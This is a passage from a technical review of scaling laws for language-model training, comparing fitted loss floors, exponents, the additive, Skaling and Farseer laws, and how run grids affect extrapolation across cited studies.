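In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues measured how the floor and the exponents change as training data become more like real language. Their first dataset contained no language, only random walks on a graph of 8,192 points with about 53,000 randomly placed links. Each step of a walk goes to a randomly chosen neighbour, and a small transformer had to predict the next point. Since a point has about 13 neighbours on average, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 2.6 nats.

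Neither the graph nor the walks contain any power law, but the losses of two-layer transformers still followed power laws towards a floor, with a mean size exponent of 1.03 and a mean data exponent of 0.75. Some theories trace scaling laws to power laws in the data, such as the way a few words account for most of a text. This experiment shows that scaling laws can arise without such patterns, though the patterns may still matter for language.

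The group then created artificial texts of increasing complexity from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The simplest was a bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. One- and two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu generated the next two. For each text, the group trained two-layer transformers and fitted separate curves against N and D, each with its own constant. The smallest constant served as a rough estimate of the entropy.

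| Training text | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Mean size exponent | Mean data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The floor falls because more of the earlier text helps predict the next token. The size exponent nearly halves between the first two rows, while the data exponent changes much less. The last step, to natural language, hardly changes the size exponent when the training settings are the same. Changing the settings had a larger effect, since the group's other natural-language experiments, which used different settings, gave a size exponent of only 0.35.

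On the bigram text, a simple counting program could estimate the probability of every pair of tokens from their frequencies, and the gap between its loss and the entropy would eventually shrink as 1/D, a data exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent was 0.55, so the exponent depends on the learner as well as the text.

### Small models and short contexts

Barkeshli's estimates also show that the fitting method and the models can raise the floor. When the group fitted the additive law to two-layer models with a context of 100 tokens, the floor for natural language was 2.80 nats, well below 3.18. Both floors are for FineWeb-Edu, so at most one of them can be its entropy.

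Much of the difference may come from model size. If N is fixed and only D grows, the loss approaches E + A/N^α, not E. The widest models in the 100-token experiment had roughly 200 to 300 million parameters, and for that size the additive fit gives E + A/N^α as 3.2 to 3.3 nats. Curves for models that small would be expected to give an estimate of about 3.18.

Even 2.80 is about a nat above the floor in Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla runs. Differences in text and tokenizer contribute to the gap, but the model's two layers and 100-token context should also each raise the lowest loss it can reach. Results on artificial text support the point about layers. Text generated by a four-layer transformer gave almost the same results as text from a two-layer one, and the group suspects that a two-layer model cannot clearly distinguish them. If so, any extra structure in the four-layer text adds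 to the fitted floor.

### Does the best split depend on the training text?

Early evidence suggested that the training text has little effect on how best to divide compute between model size and training data. Besides their main training mix, Hoffmann and colleagues tested C4 and GitHub code, with four IsoFLOP curves for each. The exponent a, which describes how the optimal model size grows with compute, was 0.50 for C4 and 0.53 for code. They concluded that the result does not depend on the data set as long as the model sees each text only once. But the loss depended heavily on the text. Chinchilla's was 0.667 bits per byte on web pages and 0.337 on code.

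DeepSeek found larger differences in 2024. Its exponent for the growth of the best model size with compute was 0.450 on an early version of its own training data, 0.524 on a newer version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 2.8, 3.3 or 3.8 times as large, respectively. DeepSeek judged that data quality improved in that order and concluded that better data justify putting more of any extra compute into model size.

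Ardalani's team tested data quality more systematically, training over 2,000 models on 23 versions of the same web crawl. It applied filters one after another and fitted the additive law to the results. The table gives the exponents for one sequence of filters.

| Filters applied so far | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 0.351 | 0.254 |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.434 | 0.198 |
| Badly formatted pages removed | 0.410 | 0.195 |
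| Exact duplicates removed | 0.350 | 0.209 |

The exponents do not consistently rise or fall as the text gets cleaner. In the team's plots of the best split between model size and tokens, the model-size exponent a was 0.48 for the starting text and between 0.30 and 0.34 for four filtered versions. Filtering therefore favoured more tokens over larger models, the opposite of DeepSeek's conclusion. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions.

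These differences are hard to trust because many of the fitted floors are implausible. The laws behind the plots have floors between 0.05 and 0.50 nats per token, far below any of the Chinchilla estimates. The ordinary additive fit gave a floor below 0.1 for 59 per cent of 299 pairs of training and test texts. Such low floors were more common when the two texts differed or when there were few runs. Even with matching texts, the floor fell to zero unless the runs included models with more than 2 billion parameters and more than 5 billion training tokens.

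A floor that is too low makes the fitted exponents too small, which probably happened in the study's filtering experiments. Those runs stopped at 40 billion tokens, and the starting text had a floor of 0.35 and a β of 0.23. In a separate set of experiments with rewritten text, training continued to 200 billion tokens, and ordinary web text had a floor of 1.42 and a β of 0.32. Both are web text, so much of the difference probably comes from the range of the runs.

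Ardalani and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the fits with a penalty that pulls E towards a target value. The share of floors below 0.1 fell to 3.3 per cent, and the differences between filters remained. They take this as evidence that the text really changes the exponents. However, the target is only 5 per cent of a crude entropy estimate from single-token frequencies. If that estimate is 10 bits per token, the target is 0.35 nats, about a fifth of Chinchilla's floor. A more realistic target would make the test more convincing.

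The study also tested whether word frequencies explain the exponents. In most texts, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank (Zipf's law). Across 12 of the filtered texts, the steepness of this decline was almost uncorrelated with β (−0.005) and only weakly correlated with α (−0.37), so word frequencies alone are evidently too simple a measure to explain the exponents.

### Predicting the data exponent from the text

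A more detailed theory comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. It predicts how fast loss falls with data from two measurable properties of a text. The first is γ, the rate at which uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context. The second, here called κ, is the rate at which the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the data exponent.)

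The argument has three steps:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−κ). In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations falls as D^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise, so the usable context grows as D^(1/(2κ)).
2. Deep networks quickly learn to make good use of whatever context is usable. The loss is then close to the entropy for that length of context, which is above its limit by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).
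3. Substituting the usable context for n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2κ)).

The predicted data exponent is therefore γ/(2κ), with nothing left to fit to the scaling curve.

The team tested this on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured κ by counting how often pairs of tokens occur at each distance. To estimate γ, they trained models and recorded how the loss fell as the context got longer.

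| Text | γ | κ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, training on ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss by about 35 per cent.

The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the uncertainty over most of the range tested. They also plotted the loss separately for each context length. The theory predicts that these curves will coincide when rescaled by its rule, and they nearly did. Finally, the researchers checked the assumption in step 2. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

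The usable context in the tests reached only a few tens of tokens, while modern models use contexts of 100,000 or more. In WikiText, the correlations weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it. The prediction uses only the first rate, so the exponent might change with more data.

The predicted exponents are also not directly comparable with the β of an additive fit. The team estimated γ from a plain power law for the loss, without subtracting a floor, and compared the predictions with learning curves plotted the same way. Fitting without a floor gives a smaller exponent than fitting with one. The theory also assumes that neither model size nor training time limits the loss. In the Chinchilla runs, more tokens also meant more training, so β reflects the effects of both.

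The theory implies that a broad class of deep networks should have the same data exponent on the same text and differ only in their coefficients. In support of this, Cagnetta and colleagues found nearly the same γ for several kinds of transformer and for Mamba, a recurrent design. A shared data exponent would justify giving both Olmo families the same β, but not the same α, which the theory does not cover. Shallow networks should do worse because they fail to learn quickly within the usable context.

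The theory conflicts with Liu and Gore's, in which β is 1/3 for any ordinary text. It also cannot explain the random walks, where only the current point matters, so a longer usable context brings no benefit. Power laws in the loss probably have more than one cause.

### Comparing losses on two texts

A different way to separate the effects of text and architecture is to compare a model's losses on two texts. Suppose that loss falls with compute as E_x + K_x/C^(p_x) on text x and as E_y + K_y/C^(p_y) on text y. Eliminating C gives

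L_y = E_y + k·(L_x − E_x)^s

where s = p_y/p_x and k = K_y/K_x^s. This is a loss-to-loss law. Compute has dropped out, so a design that merely saves the same fraction of compute on both texts moves models further along the curve without changing its shape.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes the curve. They trained Llama transformers and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters on three text collections, and also included published models in the analysis. They compared losses on general text with losses on the correct answers to test questions.

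Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Replacing Llama with Mamba or changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made little difference. The tokenizer had only a minor effect once the team measured loss in bits per byte. Some published models were clearly off the curve, which the team thinks may be because they use the same weights for the embeddings and the output layer.

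If two architectures trained on the same text reach the same loss on general text, they should do about equally well on the test questions. This fits the view that architecture mainly affects how much compute is needed to reach a given loss. It does not prove that the architectures have the same floor, because one with a higher floor could follow the same curve between loss and test performance but stop earlier.

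The comparison is also too coarse to rule out small differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for visible shifts between curves, while the two finished Olmo models differ by only 0.03 nats. Ai2's token-level results suggest that transformers and hybrids would not follow exactly the same curve if one of the texts were highly repetitive, because the hybrid's advantage nearly disappears on repeated passages.

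## Do model size and data act separately, as the formula assumes?

The additive law gives model size and training data separate terms, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. With the constants from Besiroglu's refit, going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.10 nats whether the model has 100 million parameters or 10 billion. Several groups have found that large models gain more from extra data than small ones do. The discrepancy is small, but it can shift the fitted exponents and loss floors that researchers compare between families.

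### Sums and coupled forms

In the additive law, the slope of the loss with respect to D is −βB/D^(β+1). This slope does not contain N, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of data changes with model size, is zero. The same is true of any law of the form f(N) + g(D) + E.

Kaplan's group had used a different formula for N and D together:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

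where N_c and D_c are constants. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, the aim was a formula that expands in whole powers of 1/D when D is large. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) interprets it as a bottleneck: when data are plentiful only model size limits the loss, and when the model is very large only data do.

The exponent outside the brackets couples model size and data. Suppose the size term inside the brackets is 4 for a small model and 1 for a large one, and the data term is 4 with little data and 1 with plenty.

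| Outer exponent | Model | Loss with little data | Loss with plenty | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | large | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | small | 2.83 | 2.24 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | large | 2.24 | 1.41 | 0.82 |

When the outer exponent is 1, the formula is a plain sum, so the small and large models gain equally from the same increase in data. When it is 0.5, the large model gains more, and the mixed derivative of loss with respect to model size and data is negative.

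### Measuring the mixed derivative

Videau and colleagues measured the mixed derivative on 404 training runs from Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues made public in *Predictable Scale* (2025). The runs cover models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens. Around each point, Videau's team fitted a small polynomial surface to the neighbouring runs, weighting the nearest most heavily, and read the derivatives from its coefficients. This method does not assume any scaling law.

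The mixed derivative was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, but the effect is modest. According to the team's summary of the slopes, ten times as much data raises the benefit of a further increase in model size by about 35 per cent, and ten times as many parameters raise the benefit of extra data by about 17 per cent.

Farseer had already found the interaction between model size and data with a simpler test. For each model size N, it subtracted the loss at √2·D tokens from the loss at D tokens. Under an additive law, this difference depends only on D, but in Farseer's runs it also depended on N.

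When a plain sum is fitted to such runs, its errors form a saddle pattern. It predicts too low a loss for a small model trained on a lot of text or a large model trained on little, and too high a loss when model size and data are both small or both large. Videau's team found that the errors were small in the middle of the grid and reached several per cent in the corners where size and data were most out of balance. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same interaction in the team's own transformers, which had 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

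### One extra exponent

Videau's team proposed the Skaling law, which adds one number, k, to the additive law:

L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

At k = 1 this is the additive law. If u stands for the sum in brackets, the mixed derivative is

k(k−1)·u^(k−2)·(αA/N^(α+1))·(βB/D^(β+1))

which is zero at k = 1 and negative for any k between 0 and 1. Kaplan's formula is the special case with E = 0 and β = 1, where k has to set both the data exponent and the strength of the coupling. Beck's team had fitted the same formula to xLSTM, with γ in place of k.

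A more obvious fix is to keep the sum and add a product term, G/(N^μ·D^ν). The term gives a negative mixed derivative only if G is negative, but then the law can predict that a larger model does worse when data are scarce. Videau's team and Ajroldi's team both rejected this fix for that reason.

As in the xLSTM fit, the outer exponent k changes what A, B, α and β mean, so their values cannot be compared with the additive law's. The additive law's α corresponds to αk here, and its A corresponds to A^k. The table gives fits to the Farseer runs and to SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs that Videau's team trained.

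| Runs | Law | α | β | k | αk | βk | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| SK-Grid | additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

The converted exponents still disagree because the floors also differ. A k below 1 makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, so a lower floor is enough to fit the flattening of the curve. Videau and colleagues do not interpret the Farseer floor of 0.03 as a sign that the true floor is almost zero. None of their runs are large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot separate a slowly falling term from a constant.

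### How much the errors shrink

The team fitted each law to part of each grid and predicted the rest. The held-out runs included the largest models, the longest training runs and a "far" set beyond the grid in both model size and token count. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the loss. The L-shaped grid contains only the low-compute edges of the full grid, with small models at every token count and every model size at the lowest token counts.

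| Runs used for fitting | Law | Inside the grid | Larger models | More data | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full | additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer, full | Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Farseer, L-shaped | additive | 2.51 | 4.32 | 3.29 | 9.82 |
| Farseer, L-shaped | Skaling | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| SK-Grid, full | additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
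| SK-Grid, full | Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| SK-Grid, L-shaped | additive | 2.19 | 6.09 | 3.63 | 14.63 |
| SK-Grid, L-shaped | Skaling | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

The Skaling law does better in every row, and its advantage is largest on the L-shaped grids. These grids took about a tenth of the full grid's compute on Farseer and about a fifth on SK-Grid. An additive law fitted to an L-shaped grid has to extrapolate from the edges to the middle and the far corner, and it cannot represent the interaction between model size and data.

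The far results are less clear. On Farseer, the full-grid errors are 2.46 per cent for the additive law and 2.31 for the Skaling law, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated fits. On SK-Grid the improvement is large, but the far set has only three runs. The floor, E, also contributes to the additive law's far errors. When Videau's team fitted the additive law to differences between runs, which cancel E, its far error on Farseer fell from 2.46 to 0.79 per cent, well below the Skaling law's. On SK-Grid it fell only from 5.17 to 3.67 per cent, so the missing coupling seems to matter more there.

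Ajroldi's team independently tested both laws by fitting them to their smaller models and predicting the losses of their 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0056 with the Skaling law and 0.0174 with the additive law. They estimated k at 0.41, the same value Videau's team found on Farseer.

The strength of the coupling varies. The value of k was about 0.77 on the recovered Chinchilla runs and 0.77 to 0.90 on a set of models trained on code. On the Chinchilla runs, the Skaling law was no more accurate overall than the additive law. Videau and colleagues suggest that tuning may be part of the reason, since badly chosen learning rates could hide or distort the interaction.

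### A data exponent that changes with model size

The Farseer law handles the interaction with more freedom. It can be written as

L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^(β(N))

so each model size has its own floor, data coefficient and data exponent. Each of the three is an exponential of the form exp(s·N^p + t), which makes nine numbers in all. In the published fit, β(N) falls from about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters to 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. The larger model still gains more from extra data, because it has a larger data term to reduce. The Farseer team argues that the additive law's single β averages over such differences and so works best for medium-sized models.

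On six test runs outside the grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the Farseer law had an average error of 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for the additive law. But the Farseer law's nine coefficients are hard to fit. The Farseer team estimated them in stages, starting with the differences in loss between neighbouring token counts. An ordinary search over all nine at once gave errors about ten times larger, even with more than 30,000 starting points.

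Other groups disagree about how well the Farseer law works. In Videau's refits to the full grids, it was less accurate than the additive law inside the grid and on longer training runs. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) tested both laws on the tenth of the Farseer runs that used the most compute, and found errors of about 0.7 per cent for the Farseer law and 2.2 per cent for the additive law. On four other published collections of runs, the Farseer law had no consistent advantage.

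Bryant and Liu also proposed their own law, with eight fitted numbers. It caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing, and adds a term for overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks with data. Both changes make the mixed derivative negative. On the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, their law's error was about 0.8 per cent, against 2.3 per cent for the additive law, so the additive form may be slightly wrong there too.

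The choice of law can change whether the estimated best number of tokens per parameter rises or falls with the compute budget. Fitted to the Farseer runs, the Farseer law implies that this number rises steadily, while the additive law implies that it hardly changes. The Skaling law and the local surfaces that Videau's team fitted without a scaling law both imply that it falls. At 2×10^25 FLOPs, the additive law gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law and the local surfaces give 20 to 40.

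The estimated loss floor is just as sensitive to the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted both laws to 117 runs. The additive law gave a floor of 0.22 with an average error of 1.03 per cent, and the Farseer law gave a floor of zero with an average error of 0.82 per cent. The paper suggests that loss on code may therefore have no lower limit. But the Farseer law has no separate constant for the floor, and when U(N) falls with N, as it does here, it must approach zero as N grows. The zero floor is therefore a consequence of the formula and not evidence about code.

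### Replacing the formula with regression

Barkeshli's group went further and recommended giving up the additive formula for calculating the best split. They used two standard machine-learning methods, a small neural network and kernel regression (which predicts a run's loss from the losses of similar runs), to predict the loss from N and D on 240 of the recovered Chinchilla runs. They fitted each method to 80 per cent of the runs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Both methods had roughly half the additive law's mean squared error on the test runs.

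The group acknowledges that these fits are not interpretable. None of the network's more than 260,000 weights corresponds to a loss floor or an exponent. The network can still be used to find the best split of compute between model size and data numerically, and this gave allocation exponents of a = 0.482 and b = 0.504, close to the additive law's 0.513 and 0.487. But it can't be used to tell whether one architecture has a larger data exponent than another.

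The held-out runs were chosen at random, so the test also measures only how well the method predicts runs like those already seen. The regressions behaved erratically near the edges of the data, and the group usually had to cut off the ends of the compute range by hand, which makes the method a poor choice for forecasting larger runs.

### The case for keeping the additive law

Inside the grid, the additive law's average error was 0.77 per cent on Farseer and 0.81 per cent on SK-Grid. It has only five parameters to fit, which matters for a team with a few dozen runs, and each parameter has a plain meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the two terms expose two ways to waste compute, by training a model too small to represent what more data could teach it or one too large to train properly on the available data. Under the Skaling law the terms keep these roles, but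 neither can be read separately as an amount of loss in nats.

Barkeshli's group objects that the additive law lacks theoretical support and conflicts with results from some simple models. Some theories do support it. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a slightly more general law with the same three terms, of which the additive law is a special case. The measured interaction between model size and data suggests that such derivations are approximations, at least for the models in the Farseer, SK-Grid and OpenEuroLLM runs.

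Inside the grid, the additive law had an R² of 0.995 on Farseer and 0.992 on SK-Grid, but it made the errors shown above outside the grid. The R² values above 0.997 for the Olmo fits therefore do not rule out an interaction between model size and data.

### Why both families need the same grid

When a formula is slightly wrong, its best-fitting coefficients depend on the model sizes and amounts of data that the runs cover. Videau's fits show how large this effect can be within one family, since they used the same models and training recipe and differed only in which runs were included.

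| Runs | Law | α, full grid | α, L-shaped | E, full grid | E, L-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | additive | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| SK-Grid | additive | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

The additive law's α rose by 0.12 and 0.18. The free fits to the Olmo transformer and hybrid differ by only 0.026. Repeated fits to the same kind of grid varied by 0.02 at most, so a bootstrap would give no warning. (In both L-shaped SK-Grid fits, A stopped at the upper limit of the search, so those two values of α are less certain.)

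Two identical families could therefore appear to have different exponents if one team trained mostly small models for a long time and another trained larger models briefly. Training both families at the same model sizes and token counts makes the distortion similar. Merrill's team nearly did this, although the hybrids were somewhat larger than the matching transformers. Their grid also avoids the most unbalanced combinations of model size and data, but the projected 1.9-fold saving is for large models trained on very little data, where an additive law tends to predict too low a loss.

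Even on a shared grid, if two architectures have the same α and β but different values of k, additive fits will turn the difference in k into a difference in exponents or floors. With 35 points per family, separate estimates of k would probably be too uncertain. A team could instead fit both families with k fixed at 1 and then at 0.4, and check whether the same family has the lower floor or the larger exponent in both cases.

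Farseer fitted its scaling law separately to two training mixes, one with 85 per cent English text and one with 50 per cent. It then mapped the percentage difference in predicted loss on English text over the whole range of N and D, instead of comparing the fitted constants. The predicted ranking of the mixes reversed at larger scales, so a comparison at a few small sizes would have favoured the wrong mix for a large model.

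## How far can a fitted law be trusted beyond its own runs?

When researchers test a fitted law, they usually report the error in its predicted loss as a percentage of that loss, and good fits often have errors below 1 per cent. But most of the loss is the irreducible floor, so a small percentage error in the total can be a much larger percentage error in the part that can be reduced.

### What a one per cent error means

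At a loss of 2.1 nats, a 1 per cent error is 0.021 nats. Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla runs has a floor of 1.82 nats, so more parameters and data can reduce the loss by at most 0.28 nats. The error is about 7 per cent of this reducible loss, and that share grows as models improve. The table uses the refitted law, and its last column shows how much more compute it would take to lower the loss by 1 per cent with the best split between model size and data.

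| Loss | Reducible loss | 1% of the loss | Share of reducible loss | Compute to lower the loss by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0.68 | 0.025 | 4% | 1.2 times |
| 2.10 | 0.28 | 0.021 | 7% | 1.5 times |
| 1.97 | 0.16 | 0.020 | 13% | 2.1 times |
| 1.90 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 23% | 4.3 times |

For a model like Chinchilla, in the third row, a 1 per cent error in the predicted loss corresponds to misjudging the compute by a factor of two. Choshen's group usually expects an error of 4 per cent at best. At a loss of 2.1, that is 30 per cent of the reducible loss.

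Errors this small can still make the ranking of two families uncertain. Suppose two families differ by 0.03 nats at a loss of about 2.1, roughly as the two finished Olmo models do, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The error in the predicted gap then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.030 nats, and the forecasts put the wrong family ahead about one time in six.

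The risk of ranking the two families wrongly is much lower if their forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. They could, because the additive law ignores the interaction between model size and data in both families. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The accuracy of each forecast is therefore not enough to judge how reliable the ranking is. Testing the ranking requires a large finished model from each family, and the Olmo team had such a pair only at 7 billion parameters.

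### Why runs at one token ratio are not enough

The choice of small runs matters as much as their number. A convenient plan is to train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, such as 20. If c is that number, then D = cN, and the additive law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/c^β)/N^β

Both terms are now power laws in N. Every larger model has also seen more data, so the runs show how fast the loss falls but not which of the two caused it. If α and β are equal, the terms merge completely:

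L = E + (A + B/c^α)/N^α

The runs can then determine the sum A + B/c^α but not A and B separately. For example, the table gives the reducible loss of a one-billion-parameter model under two laws with the same floor and α = β = 0.35.

| Law | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 400 tokens per parameter | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 500, B = 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 52 |
| A = 900, B = 859 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.9 |

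At 20 tokens per parameter, the two laws agree for models of every size, so even perfect measurements at that ratio could not distinguish them. At 400 tokens per parameter, they differ by 0.18 nats, and they imply very different ways to allocate a compute budget.

When α and β differ slightly, the two terms fall at slightly different rates, so precise data could in principle separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows that this is hard because the condition number for A and B, which measures how unevenly the data constrain the two coefficients, grows as 1/(α − β)². For Chinchilla's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the researchers calculated that runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio would leave a confidence interval for A about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the sum.

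Training at several ratios helps if they are far enough apart. To check a plan in advance, calculate x = c^(−β) for each ratio, using a rough value of β from earlier work. When α and β are close, the condition number for A and B is approximately

(1 + mean of x²)² / (variance of x)

The table applies this formula with β = 0.28.

| Tokens per parameter in the runs | Approximate condition number |
|---|---|
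| 12 ratios from 1 to 5 | 250 |
| 20 and 100 | 210 |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 (Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid) | 130 |
| 20 and 400 | 80 |

The researchers aim for a condition number of 100 or less. Of the 24 published plans they could reconstruct, 13 missed this target, most by less than a factor of four. They say the typical failure leaves the split between model size and data poorly determined but doesn't make the fit useless. The Olmo plan is a borderline case, because the exact condition number also depends on the model sizes. For the plan with ratios of 20 and 100, the exact value on the researchers' own model sizes was 80, well below the estimate in the table. Meeting the target doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients, since the exponents and the floor are uncertain too.

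### Twelve ratios against a grid

The same team tested the effect of coverage by training about 1,900 small transformers, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five text collections. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other paired each of 10 model sizes with each of 12 token counts, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens. Both sets used the same architecture and training settings. The team fitted four scaling laws, including the additive law, to each set and used them to predict the loss of runs just outside both sets.

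| Average result | 12 ratios | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the runs used for fitting | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| R² on held-out runs | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Root-mean-square error on held-out runs | 0.237 | 0.156 |

Laws fitted to the runs at 12 ratios matched their own data more closely than laws fitted to the grid did, but they made worse predictions. The grid gave better predictions in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons, but these reused the same trained models and varied only the random starting points of the fits. It is fairer to count the 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, and the grid had the lower average error in 49 of them.

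The two sets also led to different advice on how to divide compute. On Wikipedia text, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36 under the 12-ratio fit and as C^0.68 under the grid fit. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be 2.3 times as large under the 12-ratio fit and 4.8 times as large under the grid fit. The grid fit is not a reliable reference here either, because its fitted floor was zero, the lowest value the search allowed.

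Results from larger models are less clear. The team also drew subsets from ten public collections of training runs, some with models above one billion parameters. Subsets that formed a grid won only about half of the comparisons with equally large subsets at fixed ratios. They won 53 to 76 per cent when the grid met the chosen target for the condition number and the fixed-ratio subset did not. A wide spread of ratios therefore seems to matter more than the grid layout.

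### Which methods extrapolate best?

Researchers also have to choose a sampling method and a fitting method, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of the two. A team led from the University of Freiburg trained more than 1,000 language models of 16 million to one billion parameters, and a similar number of models that match images with captions. The team then trained a regression model to predict the loss for any combination of settings, so it could simulate 100 training runs in under a minute.

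The simulated studies of language models could use runs of up to 10^19 FLOPs and had to predict the best loss and the best model size at 20 times that compute. The team tested four ways of choosing runs:

- fixed model sizes, each with several token counts
- fixed compute budgets, as in the IsoFLOP method
- random settings
- CARBS, a search program that uses earlier results to choose the next run.

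The additive law predicted loss more accurately overall than a plain power law in compute. The team attributes this to the additive law's five adjustable numbers, which let it represent the loss floor. But no combination of law and method for choosing runs was best everywhere. When CARBS chose the runs, the plain power law predicted language-model loss better.

A different method was better for predicting the best model size. It draws a power law through the best run at each level of compute, and it worked well if the runs came from fixed model sizes or fixed budgets. The additive law could predict the loss well and still give the wrong size, because the size it gives depends on the individual coefficients, which the runs may not determine. Runs chosen by random sampling or CARBS had no clear line of best runs to fit, so the additive law was the only workable choice for them. It failed for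 the image-and-caption models, whose compute does not follow the formula C = 6ND.

The methods ranked in the same order at 10 and 20 times the compute. The simulation can detect large failures but is too coarse to rank close families. On held-out language-model runs, the regression model's median error was 0.01, but its root-mean-square error was 0.27, which suggests a few very large misses. In the studies with fixed model sizes or budgets, the team also drew the learning rate and similar settings at random, whereas a real developer would tune them.

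### An overtrained model predicted from five small runs

A well-planned study can extrapolate much further than 20 times. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) predicted the losses of two models from runs that together took about 300 times less compute. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and was overtrained on 900 billion tokens, far more than the best split of compute between parameters and tokens would give it. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, close to the best split. Both predictions were within 0.7 per cent of the actual loss.

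The researchers assumed that α and β are equal. With c tokens per parameter, N is √(C/(6c)) and D is √(cC/6), so the additive law becomes

L = E + (a·c^η + b·c^(−η))/C^η

where η = α/2, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B, not the allocation exponents. Changing c multiplies the reducible loss by a constant and leaves the exponent η alone. On logarithmic axes, models trained at different ratios should therefore lie on parallel lines. The team saw this pattern at ratios from 20 to 640.

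The fit used only five runs to estimate four numbers. Four of the runs used models with 11 to 411 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth used an 11-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter. All the information about the separate effects of model size and data came from the fifth run, because runs at a single ratio leave those effects ambiguous.

The success also depended on preparation. Gadre's team searched 435 small models for good settings and kept four whose losses followed the trend of the best ones. It also compared that trend with models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, so the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was not completely blind. Predictions became unreliable at 5 tokens per parameter. They were also often poor for loss on code when the models were trained on filtered English web text.

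A 0.7 per cent error at a loss of 2.5 is 0.018 nats. That is small enough for planning a training run, but it is more than half the gap in loss between the two finished Olmo models.

### Placing other developers' models on a fitted curve

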